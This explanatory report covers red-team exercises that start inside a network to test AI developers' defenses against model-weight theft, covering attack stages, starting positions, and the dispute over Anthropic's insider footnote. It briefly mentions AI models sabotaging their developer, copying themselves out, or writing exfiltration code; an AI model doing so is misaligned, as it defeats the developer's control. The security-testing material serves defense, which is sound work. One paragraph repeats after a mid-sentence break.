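# Assumed-Breach and Insider-Scenario Exercises as Tests of Defenses Against AI Model Weight Theft

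## Exercises that start inside the network, and how model weights could be stolen

An assumed-breach exercise is a security test in which the testers start with a foothold inside an organization's network. In an insider-scenario exercise, the testers act as an employee or contractor and use that person's legitimate access. Both skip the break-in, so the testers can spend their time and money on finding out whether an intruder can move around, reach something valuable and leave with it, and whether anyone notices. Several central banks have included such tests in their guidance for the financial sector. For a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, the valuable thing is the files that hold the models' weights.

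### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Training is very expensive, but afterwards a computer needs little more than the weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) to run the model. RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting weights and found that running a model costs far less than training it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a large language model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Getting the architecture is no great obstacle for a thief, since many engineers have to know it and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights.

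Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse work only while the developer runs the model. The developer monitors the requests that customers send through its API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the model, and trains the model to refuse dangerous ones. Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, pointed out in an interview that neither safeguard works after a theft (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The developer can't monitor thieves who run their own copy, and some further training can remove the refusals.

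The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. It can close a customer's account or wipe its own servers, but it can't delete files from someone else's disks, and whoever holds the copy can make more. RAND counts at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a model then near the frontier leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. An alarm that goes off the next morning is therefore much less useful after a theft of weights than after the theft of a password, which the company can still change.

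Luisa Rodriguez raised the objection to Nevo that newer models soon overtake a stolen one. He partly agreed when the concern is competition between countries, although a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He disagreed when the concern is catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model arrives.

Developers have to use the weights, which puts copies in several places. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and deployment on the premises of a separate organization. Copies may therefore sit on training clusters, researchers' servers, the inference servers that answer users' requests, and machines owned by a cloud provider or partner. RAND notes that one less secure extra copy is enough for a theft even where security is otherwise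 comprehensive. An exercise that targets only the production servers therefore does not test whether an attacker could steal a copy that a research team made for its own work.

### A theft in three stages

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework under which financial firms have testers attack their live systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) divides such an attack into three phases, "in", "through" and "out", which also fit a theft of weights well. The SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, included all three phases. Nevo described the campaign in his interview as the estimated work of a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence.

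Initial access is the stage in which an outsider gains control of a machine or an account on the network. Phishing, a stolen password or a flaw in unpatched software is often enough. The SolarWinds attackers hid a backdoor in software updates that about 18,000 organizations installed. Strong login checks, quick patching and scrutiny of suppliers are meant to prevent initial access, but they don't stop employees, who already have it.

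Intruders seldom start on a machine that holds the weights. Reaching the weights requires lateral movement from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for about two weeks, then ran commands from human operators, including some for spreading beyond the first machines. Segmentation is meant to stop this spread by dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to another. Closer to the weights, a permitted interface lets people and programs use them without being able to copy them freely, and multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action, such as making a new full copy.

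Then the attacker has to move the data out of the organization's control, which is called exfiltration. The SolarWinds operators took emails, documents and certificates, which are small. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND treats as an advantage for the defender. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time, and it can slow a theft until it is impractical or somebody notices it. Detection matters at every stage but is not guaranteed. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, according to the estimate Nevo gave.

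Guidance differs on where the second stage, "through", ends and the third, "out", begins. In the ECB guidance, testers carry out their objective during "through", and "out" means withdrawing from the systems. The *ART Red Team Guide* (2026) from DNB, the Dutch central bank, puts data exfiltration in the "out" stage, along with fake ransomware and payments. The Dutch division is more useful for we

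<rewritten>
Guidance differs on where the second stage, "through", ends and the third, "out", begins. In the ECB guidance, testers carry out their objective during "through", and "out" means withdrawing from the systems. The *ART Red Team Guide* (2026) from DNB, the Dutch central bank, puts data exfiltration in the "out" stage, along with fake ransomware and payments. The Dutch division is more useful for model weights, because a team that stops after reaching the storage server and taking a screenshot has tested segmentation but not the egress limit, which may be the control the developer is relying on.

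### How the exercises differ from other tests, and from each other

Testing firms sell several services under overlapping names. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws and configuration errors, often in one system at a time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) contrasts this with a full red-team exercise, in which the testers (the red team) imitate a real attacker against an organization's people, processes and technology. The defending staff (the blue team) are not told about the exercise, partly to test whether they notice it. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks under the ECB guidance, and the framework treats one test every three years as the norm.

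In an assumed-breach exercise, testers imitate an attacker but skip the first stage, gaining access. DNB calls this "assumed compromise" and defines it as a test in which a leg-up replaces the "in" phase. A leg-up is help that gets the testers past a stage they have not beaten. The Dutch scheme treats this as a proper test, and a firm that runs only one scenario must run at least this one. The end-to-end version takes longer and costs more. The firm can also ask the testers to show afterwards that they could have gained the access on their own, which makes up for some of what the test lost by skipping that stage.

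Assumed-breach exercises start inside the network, as penetration tests often do. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024) distinguishes the two by purpose. An internal penetration tester tries to quickly find as many weaknesses on as many systems as possible, while an assumed-breach tester plays out one scenario towards a chosen goal. Lang works for TrustedSec, a firm that sells both services, but his distinction agrees with the central banks' documents.

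| Test | Where the testers start | What they try to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | At a given system or network, outside or inside | Which technical flaws it has |
| Full red-team exercise | Outside the organization | Whether an attacker could get all the way to the target, and whether the defenders would notice |
| Assumed-breach exercise | On a machine or account that an outsider has supposedly taken over | How far that outsider could get |
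| Insider-scenario exercise | With the access of an employee or contractor | What that person could do by abusing it |

The last two rows of the table are more similar than they look. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, describes granted access as a move towards an insider scenario and adds that such scenarios are no less valid than an attack from outside. This makes sense because an outsider with a stolen password has the same permissions as its owner. RAND also observes that measures against dishonest employees hinder outsiders who pose as employees.

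Whether testers start with a stolen foothold or legitimate access changes which controls the exercise reaches. Testers who start with a laptop from the finance department have to find out where the weights are, cross from one network segment to another, and probably run hostile software that the company's detection tools might catch. A research engineer with approved access to the weights avoids most of these obstacles, knows the systems, may need no hostile software, and can ask a friendly colleague to approve a request. An exercise that starts from the laptop is therefore a hard test of segmentation but may never reach multi-party authorization. Starting from the engineer's account tests authorization and the egress limit, though the developer learns little about segmentation.

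The engineer is a plausible attacker. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo asked listeners to imagine 50 employees with full read access to the weights, each of whom the chief executive is 98 percent sure would not steal them. If the 50 act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. The 98 percent is Nevo's illustration and nobody has measured it, but the calculation shows how small doubts add up. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

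### Where "assume breach" came from

Assumed breach started as a way of thinking about defense. Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009 and says a red team that attacked and a blue team that defended carried it out. The company announced a white paper on the practice in *Red Teaming* (2014) and said most customers had been unaware of the work. In later documentation for customers, Microsoft defines the strategy as limiting trust by treating applications, services, identities and networks as already compromised. It also says that no breach of its own systems prompted the policy.

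Shinder (2016) argued in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* that if an intruder may already be inside undetected, it could be better to shift effort from preventing attacks towards detecting and responding to them, and that red-team attacks show whether the detection and response work. According to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, Microsoft's John Walton told a Sydney conference that a move towards sophisticated insider attacks was one reason to assume a breach. The same article notes that the red-team and blue-team format came from the military.

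The strategy did not require testers to start inside, since a red team can also serve it by breaking in first. Lang attributes the separate assumed-breach test to cost, because a stealthy break-in took much longer once companies had bought software that catches suspicious behavior on laptops and servers, and not every client could pay for a test that lasted months. This is a vendor's recollection of its own market, but DNB also lists time constraints among the reasons to choose an assumed compromise. Testers may therefore start from a foothold because of a considered view of the threat or because of the budget, and readers of the results should find out which.

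AI developers have a third, stricter reason to start exercises inside the network. For the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends that a developer keep two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if every other defense has failed. Testers should attack each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system. They can hardly test an inner layer this way without starting behind the outer one. Under the same benchmark, the developer gives an outside red team employee credentials, the system's design and its code. This is expert advice, not a record of exercises and their results.

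In 2026, the field still lacked agreed standards for such work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming second among the most cost-effective things the field could do. (The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI laboratories.) Threat modeling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth. Such a system doesn't need to break in, because the developer itself runs it inside the network.

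### The question for a designer or a judge

Exercises that start inside the network test only some of the controls that would stop a theft of weights. They give no evidence about how hard it is to get in. RAND catalogues 38 attack methods in nine categories, including armed break-ins, capturing leaked electromagnetic signals, tampering with the supply chain, and imitating a model by querying it repeatedly. A team that starts with a laptop and a password will try only a few of these methods, and RAND warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another.

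Gaps in testing are harder to notice when they involve controls between the starting position and the weights. If testers start with a finance clerk's access and fail to leave the first network segment, they have shown that segmentation held against them for as long as they tried. They have not tested the permitted interface, the approval rule or the egress limit, which are the controls that would have to stop the research engineer.

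## Deciding which security claim the exercise must test

If testers given a finance clerk's access fail to reach the weights, the result is good evidence for a claim that an outsider with a clerk's stolen password would fail too, but it is hardly any evidence for a claim that no single employee could steal the weights.

A claim that an exercise can test has the form "this attacker, with this access, would probably fail", where failing means not getting a usable copy of the weights out of the developer's control. The attacker determines the skill, time and money the testers should have, and the access determines where they start. The claim includes "probably" because no defense stops every attacker. "Our weights are secure" specifies none of this, and no exercise could refute it, because the developer can always reply that the successful testers were stronger than the attackers it had in mind.

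Developers rarely publish claims in this form, so a designer has to extract them from safety policies, laws and codes of practice. This usually means reading beyond the sentence that states the goal, because the attackers tend to be listed further down, the exceptions tend to be in a footnote, and key terms may be undefined.

### RAND's levels, by attacker

RAND's 2024 report is a convenient starting point because it defines each of its five security levels by the attackers a system at that level should stop.

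| Level | Attackers the system should stop | RAND's rough size for such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with no existing access to the organization |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
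| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels. A system at the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim the system can do so.

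For exercises that start inside, the distinction between SL2 and SL3 matters most. An SL2 claim doesn't cover theft by the developer's own staff, so if testers posing as an employee steal the stand-in weights, the result is alarming but doesn't refute the claim. The same result would be strong evidence against an SL3 claim. SL4 and SL5 also cover attacks by states, which can recruit or coerce employees as well as hack. No commercial red team can match an SL5 attacker with a thousand people and a billion dollars, so a failed attempt would hardly support an SL5 claim, though a successful one could refute it.

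*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that companies use internally, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's published commitment was narrower than the claim to stop insiders that a reader could infer from this rating.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, took effect on May 14, 2025. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security part of ASL-3 also applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

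The policy's standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that attack broadly without singling Anthropic out. It excludes states that target the company specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on flaws nobody else knows about. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic summed up the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

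A footnote to "internal employees" excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic committed to robust controls only against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, and insiders working for a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it describes access, not skill, so the category includes a careless research engineer who can request an hour on the right server but not a gifted hacker in the recruiting department.

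The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an engineer who wanted to sell the weights was in scope until May 14. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls version 2.2 a minor revision that amended a footnote. Little text changed, but the change was large for anyone planning an exercise. It removed research engineers from the insiders whom the company undertook to stop, and simulating a theft by one of them is the most direct test of the controls nearest the weights.

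In the policy's changelog, the company gave a reason for each kind of model that needs ASL-3. For models that pose a weapons risk, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and it argued that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For models that can do a junior researcher's work, it worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing weights.

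The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one employee who steals the weights and posts them online gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the outcome the company was worried about. A small number of people also does not necessarily mean a small risk, as Nevo's calculation illustrated. The second reason is valid but limited, because the ASL-3 standard had to last until a model reached the next AI research threshold, which was dramatically accelerating progress, and a rival could have good reason to want the weights well before then.

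Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of its standard but still built defenses against them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes multi-party authorization for access to the weights, and the announcement mentions further work against more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did not claim that its defenses would stop the engineer. An exercise that starts from the engineer's position could still be very useful to the company's security team, but a successful theft would not show an outside judge that Anthropic had missed its published standard.

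### The dispute over who is an insider

The footnote's meaning was very much open to dispute, partly because the list of attackers includes "internal employees" while the footnote uses the term "insiders". In November 2025, the head of the online forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy (Habryka, 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*).

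Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic was not protected against corporate espionage teams, even though its own policy put them in scope. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many of their data centers, so copies of the weights must sit on machines that those companies own. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a corporate espionage team to take a copy, the team could alter access logs or redirect network traffic, and it would have almost unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights in its memory. Habryka thought a competent team could extract them without much difficulty.

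He thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. His concern was that Anthropic had written down a commitment it did not seem to be keeping, though he did not find its security choices especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all of the company's deployment environments, including cloud partners, and that it had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. He later told Habryka that the May update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

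This defense works only if people at a cloud company count as Anthropic's insiders. Habryka asked a number of people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and all took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that their reading exempted 50 to 100 people and the company's exempted 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which counts anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources as an insider. He found this a natural category because people with authorized access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons, whoever employs them. RAND's report is ambiguous because it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests there are other kinds, but discusses only employees almost everywhere else.

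The argument then moved from the meaning of "insider" to the meaning of "access". The footnote concerns access to "systems that process model weights", which a data center executive plainly has, since he can walk up to the machines. Karnofsky explained that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but still didn't know why the footnote was worded as it was. Habryka replied that if only authorized people are exempt, then everyone at the cloud companies who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to read the weights is back in scope, and his original objection stands. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said the judgment was not his to make.

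Neither side could offer much evidence. Habryka inferred the state of security from the regions where Claude is available and from industry norms. The people at Anthropic knew more but couldn't share it. Habryka said he cared less about the weights than about whether the policy meant anything, and on that point he had the stronger argument, because two people at Anthropic relied on an exclusion whose wording one of them could not explain.

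A designer needs to know whether the claim covers a technician at a partner's data center who can open the server cabinet but has no permission to read the weights. Read literally, the footnote may exempt him, but on Karnofsky's and Habryka's readings it does not. If he is in scope, at least one exercise has to start in a partner's building, with the partner's consent, from a position that no Anthropic employee holds. Anthropic's May 2025 report does require partners to run equivalent controls, including penetration testing and protections against insiders. The designer should ask for a written answer about the technician before choosing a starting position.

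### What Anthropic's policy says in 2026

Karnofsky had promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version, but Anthropic instead removed the list in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy set capability levels with required protections and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

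Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) separates the company's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company's plans include a commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer lists the attackers in scope or defines an insider.

The strongest statement about insiders, in the column of recommendations, is that once AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The statement would be an excellent claim to test, but it is not a promise by Anthropic,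 which states that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

The nearest equivalent in the company's own column is a plan to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. The target date in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, is January 1, 2027. Anthropic also keeps the old phrase about being highly protected against most attackers in the roadmap, but now as something it hopes and expects to achieve. It adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

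The claim has become harder to refute. If testers with a recruiter's laptop had stolen the stand-in weights in the summer of 2025, the theft would have been strong evidence that Anthropic was falling short of its standard. In late 2026, the same theft would show that Anthropic had not achieved what it hoped to. A designer can still test a firm commitment, because "ASL-3 protections" had a definite scope in 2025 and Anthropic has undertaken not to weaken them. The exercise plan could state that it uses the scope in version 2.2, unless Anthropic supplies a newer one. Designers can look for a newer scope in the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, because these must describe its protections and discuss how well they work.

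### Other developers, and the law

Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat insiders differently from Anthropic and from each other. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) recommends security in line with RAND's levels, based on what a model can do. For models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends roughly SL2, which excludes insiders. Insiders come into scope at SL3 or higher, which it recommends for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists security controls for highly capable models, such as restricted access and independent audits, but has no list of attackers comparable to Anthropic's. Insiders seem to be in scope by implication, but an exercise designer would have to ask OpenAI which ones.

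The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more explicit. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, and these must include insiders. Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out, and its measures include background checks on people who could get access to the weights. Appendix 4.5 covers assurance, the evidence that security measures work. It calls for frequent red-teaming to validate how the developer manages network and physical access, and periodic "personnel integrity testing" to validate the measures against insiders.

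Integrity testing presumably means checking whether staff resist temptation or pressure, for instance by having a tester ask an engineer to break a rule. It is the closest thing in these documents to an insider-scenario exercise, but it tests something different. If an engineer refuses a bribe, the developer learns that he is honest but not what would have happened if he had accepted.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Internal" parties include employees, even those who have access. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks but doesn't set a level of protection, so the testable claim has to come from the developer's framework. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required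 protections against unauthorized access "including by sophisticated actors" and did not mention insiders. Governor Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so a designer should work from the amended text.

A developer could satisfy all of these documents without running an assumed-breach exercise, because none of them requires a test that starts inside the network. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected periodic, broadly scoped testing by independent and renowned red-teamers, but did not specify where they would start. Its October 2024 plans included simulated insider threats, but the company labeled those plans non-binding. The EU Code's red-teaming of network access could start inside or outside the network. RAND's recommendation to give testers inside access is also non-binding.

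### From a policy sentence to a claim

Anthropic says in its 2025 footnote that it will "implement robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk". This sounds firm but is nearly untestable as written, because a failed exercise would not refute it. The company could reply that the controls were robust and had mitigated the risk, though not to zero.

The definition in the same footnote supplies the attacker and the access: an employee with no access to the systems that process weights and no way to request it. The main text of the standard supplies the verdict, since being "highly protected" against theft must at least mean that such a person would usually fail. The object is a full copy of the weights of a model under ASL-3. Put together, the claim reads:

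> An Anthropic employee who neither has nor can request access to the systems that process model weights would probably fail to get a complete copy of an ASL-3 model's weights out of the company's control.

An exercise can test that claim by giving testers a recruiter's laptop, account, and knowledge, and having them try to take the stand-in weights. If they get a complete copy out, the claim is refuted, or nearly so.

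The policy leaves some questions open, and the designer has to settle them before the exercise starts, because afterwards each side will prefer the answer that suits it. One is how much effort the testers may spend. RAND's figures for SL3 describe ten professionals working for several months, which is too much for a lone recruiter, while a single afternoon is clearly too little. Another is whether the testers may trick an engineer into helping or take over the engineer's account. They should be allowed to do either, because a real recruiter could try it and Anthropic's own analysis of likely attacks includes people who begin with legitimate but limited access and expand it. A tester who starts with a basic insider's access still represents a basic insider after gaining an engineer's permissions.

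Suppose the designer saves time by giving the testers the engineer's account at the outset. If they are playing the engineer, the exercise no longer tests the claim, because Anthropic excluded that person from it. If they are playing a criminal gang that has hijacked the account, the exercise does test the claim, because Anthropic lists organized cybercrime among the attackers in scope. Anthropic evidently considered this case, since one reason it gives for requiring a second approver is to make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. The login is the same in both versions, but testers playing the gang should not have the engineer's knowledge of the systems, his colleagues' trust or his physical security key. The exercise plan therefore has to record whom the testers are imitating as well as which account they hold.

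## Choosing the starting position, the target and the success condition

Once the exercise plan specifies the attacker, the designer decides what access to give the testers, which file they should try to steal, and what counts as stealing it. A bad choice on any of these can make weak defenses look strong, or the reverse.

### Five places to start

The table lists five starting positions, ordered from farthest from the weights to nearest. An exercise gives no evidence about the controls in the last column. When the testers play an insider, some of those controls have not failed, because the developer built them to let that person through.

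| Starting position | Controls the exercise tests | Controls presumed to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee's laptop and account | Segmentation, protection of other people's credentials, detection of lateral movement; the controls nearer the weights only if the testers get that far | Defenses against initial access, or the screening of that employee |
| A researcher's account with access to the computing cluster | The permitted interface, the approval rule for new copies, the egress limit, detection of unusual use | Initial-access defenses or screening, and segmentation between the office network and the cluster |
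| An infrastructure administrator's account | Whether the approval rule, the logs and the egress limit hold against someone who helps to run them | Initial-access defenses or screening, segmentation, and the extra protection on administrators' accounts |
| Two cooperating employees | The egress limit, detection, and any rule that needs a third person | Two-person approval, and the screening of both employees |
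| Code already running on a server that holds the weights | The egress limit, the server's isolation from the internet, monitoring of outgoing traffic | Segmentation, the permitted interface, and the approval rules for access |

"A researcher's account" is too vague for an exercise plan because researchers can have different levels of access to the weights. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, up to 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Testers with an account from the largest group face the output cap, while testers with an account from the smallest group mainly face the approval rule.

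Unlike the researcher, the administrator can change the controls. Testers in this position should therefore check whether they can edit the list of approvers, switch off a log or open a second route out of the network, as well as whether they can get a request approved.

Adding a second cooperating employee makes the threat much greater only if the developer's rules depend on one of the two being honest. Two recruiters can do little more than one, but a research engineer and the colleague who approves her requests can defeat a two-person rule. An exercise that starts with this pair tests what else would stop them. At SL4, RAND calls for physical security that prevents any individual or pair from reaching the machines with the weights without further approval, and checking this for pairs requires two testers.

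Hostile code could get onto a weights server through a tampered software library or a stolen administrator's account, or the AI model running there could write it. The exercise's designers don't need to decide which, because the code has the same routes out of the server in each case.

A failed theft is usually stronger evidence that the defenses work when the testers start close to the weights. If testers with a researcher's account and plenty of time can't get the weights out, testers with a recruiter's account would probably fail by the same route. But they might succeed by a different one. A recruiter might come across a forgotten copy on a shared drive that nobody playing the researcher thought to look for, and that a team confined to one production server couldn't find. A successful theft is more worrying the farther from the weights it starts, so one from a recruiter's laptop is much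 worse news than one from the production server.

Testers who start far from the weights may fail to reveal a broken inner control. Suppose a thief must get past three controls, each of which independently stops 80 percent of attempts. A thief who starts outside all three succeeds 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the innermost control does nothing, that rises only to 4 percent. Testers who start outside will still fail 96 percent of the time, so the developer will probably never learn that the control is worthless. Testers who start just in front of the innermost control will discover the problem at once.

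A developer could avoid this problem if it knew which control mattered most and started the testers there. But the experts RAND consulted agreed less about which measures matter most than about which belong at each security level. That is a good reason to use at least two starting positions, one far from the weights and one close.

### RAND's instructions to testers

At SL3, RAND leaves the choice of starting position largely to the testers. The developer hires an outside team that can imitate the relevant attackers, often including people from groups that hunt for software flaws, such as Google's Project Zero, and funds complicated attacks. The testers get employee credentials, the system's design and its code, along with any other access or information they request that lets them test a different part of the system. They are to focus especially on the interface to the weights and how it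 checks who is using it.

Letting testers ask for more access protects the exercise against a developer that picks a starting position that favors its own defenses. If the testers get stuck on a recruiter's laptop, they can ask for a researcher's account and continue. Anyone judging the result should therefore ask for a list of the requests, including which ones the developer refused.

At SL4, RAND adds two tests that start where the weights are stored. In the manual test, a team on the server or in the secure environment searches for creative ways to get information out, so that the developer can close the routes it finds. In the automated test, which some people call blue-dye testing, software inside the environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet. RAND also wants the outside team at this level to have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence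 services.

The manual test needs a clear boundary. RAND allows the protected environment to be a single machine or a whole data center. Testers who copy the file from one server to another within the data center have crossed the boundary if it surrounds a single machine, but not if it surrounds the whole data center.

Starting on the server is an efficient way to find routes for getting the weights out, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to reach the server. The SL3 exercise can provide some evidence of that. RAND expects a developer at SL4 to keep meeting all the SL3 requirements, so the two exercises are meant to be used together.

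### Leg-ups at European banks

Testers at European banks normally try to break in first and receive help only when they get stuck. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the rules for compulsory tests at large banks and other important financial firms. It closely follows the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, including the minimum of 12 weeks for the active phase. That should give testers enough time to go through every phase of an attack and reach their "flags", the objectives set in advance.

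The regulation defines a leg-up as help from the control team that lets testers continue along an attack path "where they are not able to advance on their own". The control team consists of the few people at the firm who know about the test. There must also be no reasonable alternative to the help, though a shortage of time or resources can be enough to justify it. The help may be information, such as a description of an internal system, or access, such as an account. A foothold that a bank gave its testers on the first day, before they had tried anything, would probably be hard to fit within this definition. The Dutch scheme for assumed compromise is more permissive.

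The ECB has testers plan for leg-ups before the test begins. Their plan divides the timeline into "in", "through" and "out". For each possible leg-up, it specifies the help, who grants it and by when, and how the testers ask for it. If they haven't reached the next flag in time, they can request the help, but both the control team and the supervising authority's test manager must agree. The control team prepares the access in advance so that granting it doesn't raise an alarm. This matters at an AI developer too, because a new account that suddenly appears with access to the training cluster should raise suspicion.

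Under the ECB's framework, a leg-up also should not give testers direct access to a flag or switch off a security control. An AI developer could therefore give testers a researcher's account, but it shouldn't give them the key that decrypts the target file or configure the detection software on their laptop to ignore their tools. RAND's manual test at SL4 starts testers at the weights, so it would break the ECB's rule if the flag were "reach the weights" but not if it were "get a copy out".

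The same procedure would suit a 12-week exercise at an AI developer. The testers might spend the first three weeks trying to get in from outside. If they fail, they receive an ordinary employee's laptop and have until the end of week eight to reach the cluster. If that fails too, they receive a researcher's account and spend the last four weeks trying to get the file out. The developer gets some evidence about every stage, even if a strong control stops the testers at one of them.

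The log of leg-ups then becomes part of the result. The ECB gives several reasons why testers might need help, including that they ran out of time or that the firm successfully protected itself. Successful protection is evidence that a control works, while running out of time may show only that the schedule was tight. A report that the testers reached the file in week eleven would be seriously misleading if it left out that they needed two leg-ups, or why they needed them.

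### Outsiders, nearsiders and insiders in American defense testing

Testers of US military systems often describe an attacker's position as outsider, nearsider or insider. A nearsider is generally someone who can get physically close to a system, or onto a network next to it, but has no account on it. An abstract in *2023 Cybersecurity Tech Program abstract descriptions* (2023), from ITEA, a professional association for testing and evaluation, describes assessments from the positions of the "malicious insider" and the "unauthorized intruder", a category that covers both nearsiders and outsiders.

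AI developers could use the middle category, nearsiders, for people such as a technician at a partner's data center. Giving them their own category in the plan avoids the argument over whether they are insiders.

"Insider", "nearsider" and "outsider" describe a position relative to a particular system, so the plan should name the system as well as the posture. A recruiter with a company laptop is an insider to the office network and perhaps a nearsider to the training cluster, but may have no more access to the servers that hold the weights than an outsider has. "We tested the insider posture" can therefore describe an exercise that began in any of the five positions in the table.

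### The case for skipping the break-in

Testers who must first break in have less time to try to steal the weights. In a 12-week test, a team that needs ten weeks to get past the login page has two weeks left to test segmentation, the permitted interface, the approval rule and the egress limit. The ECB explains that a bank may give its testers information because real attackers may have months to prepare and needn't respect any law or code of ethics.

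Authorized testers also cannot use some of the routes that attackers use. According to RAND, the breach of the password-manager company LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. A company can rarely authorize testers to attack its employees' personal computers. If testers fail to get in under that restriction, the restriction is part of the reason.

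The result of an entry attempt also depends on timing. RAND counts almost 30,000 software vulnerabilities reported over a decade with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10, or about eight a day. If one is reported in the developer's remote-login software during the exercise, and the testers use it before it is patched, they get in. A month earlier or later, the same team might have failed against the same defenses. RAND also expects capable attackers to have several unreported vulnerabilities at any time. Most testers won't have these, so their failure to get in is weak evidence that a state that has them would also fail.

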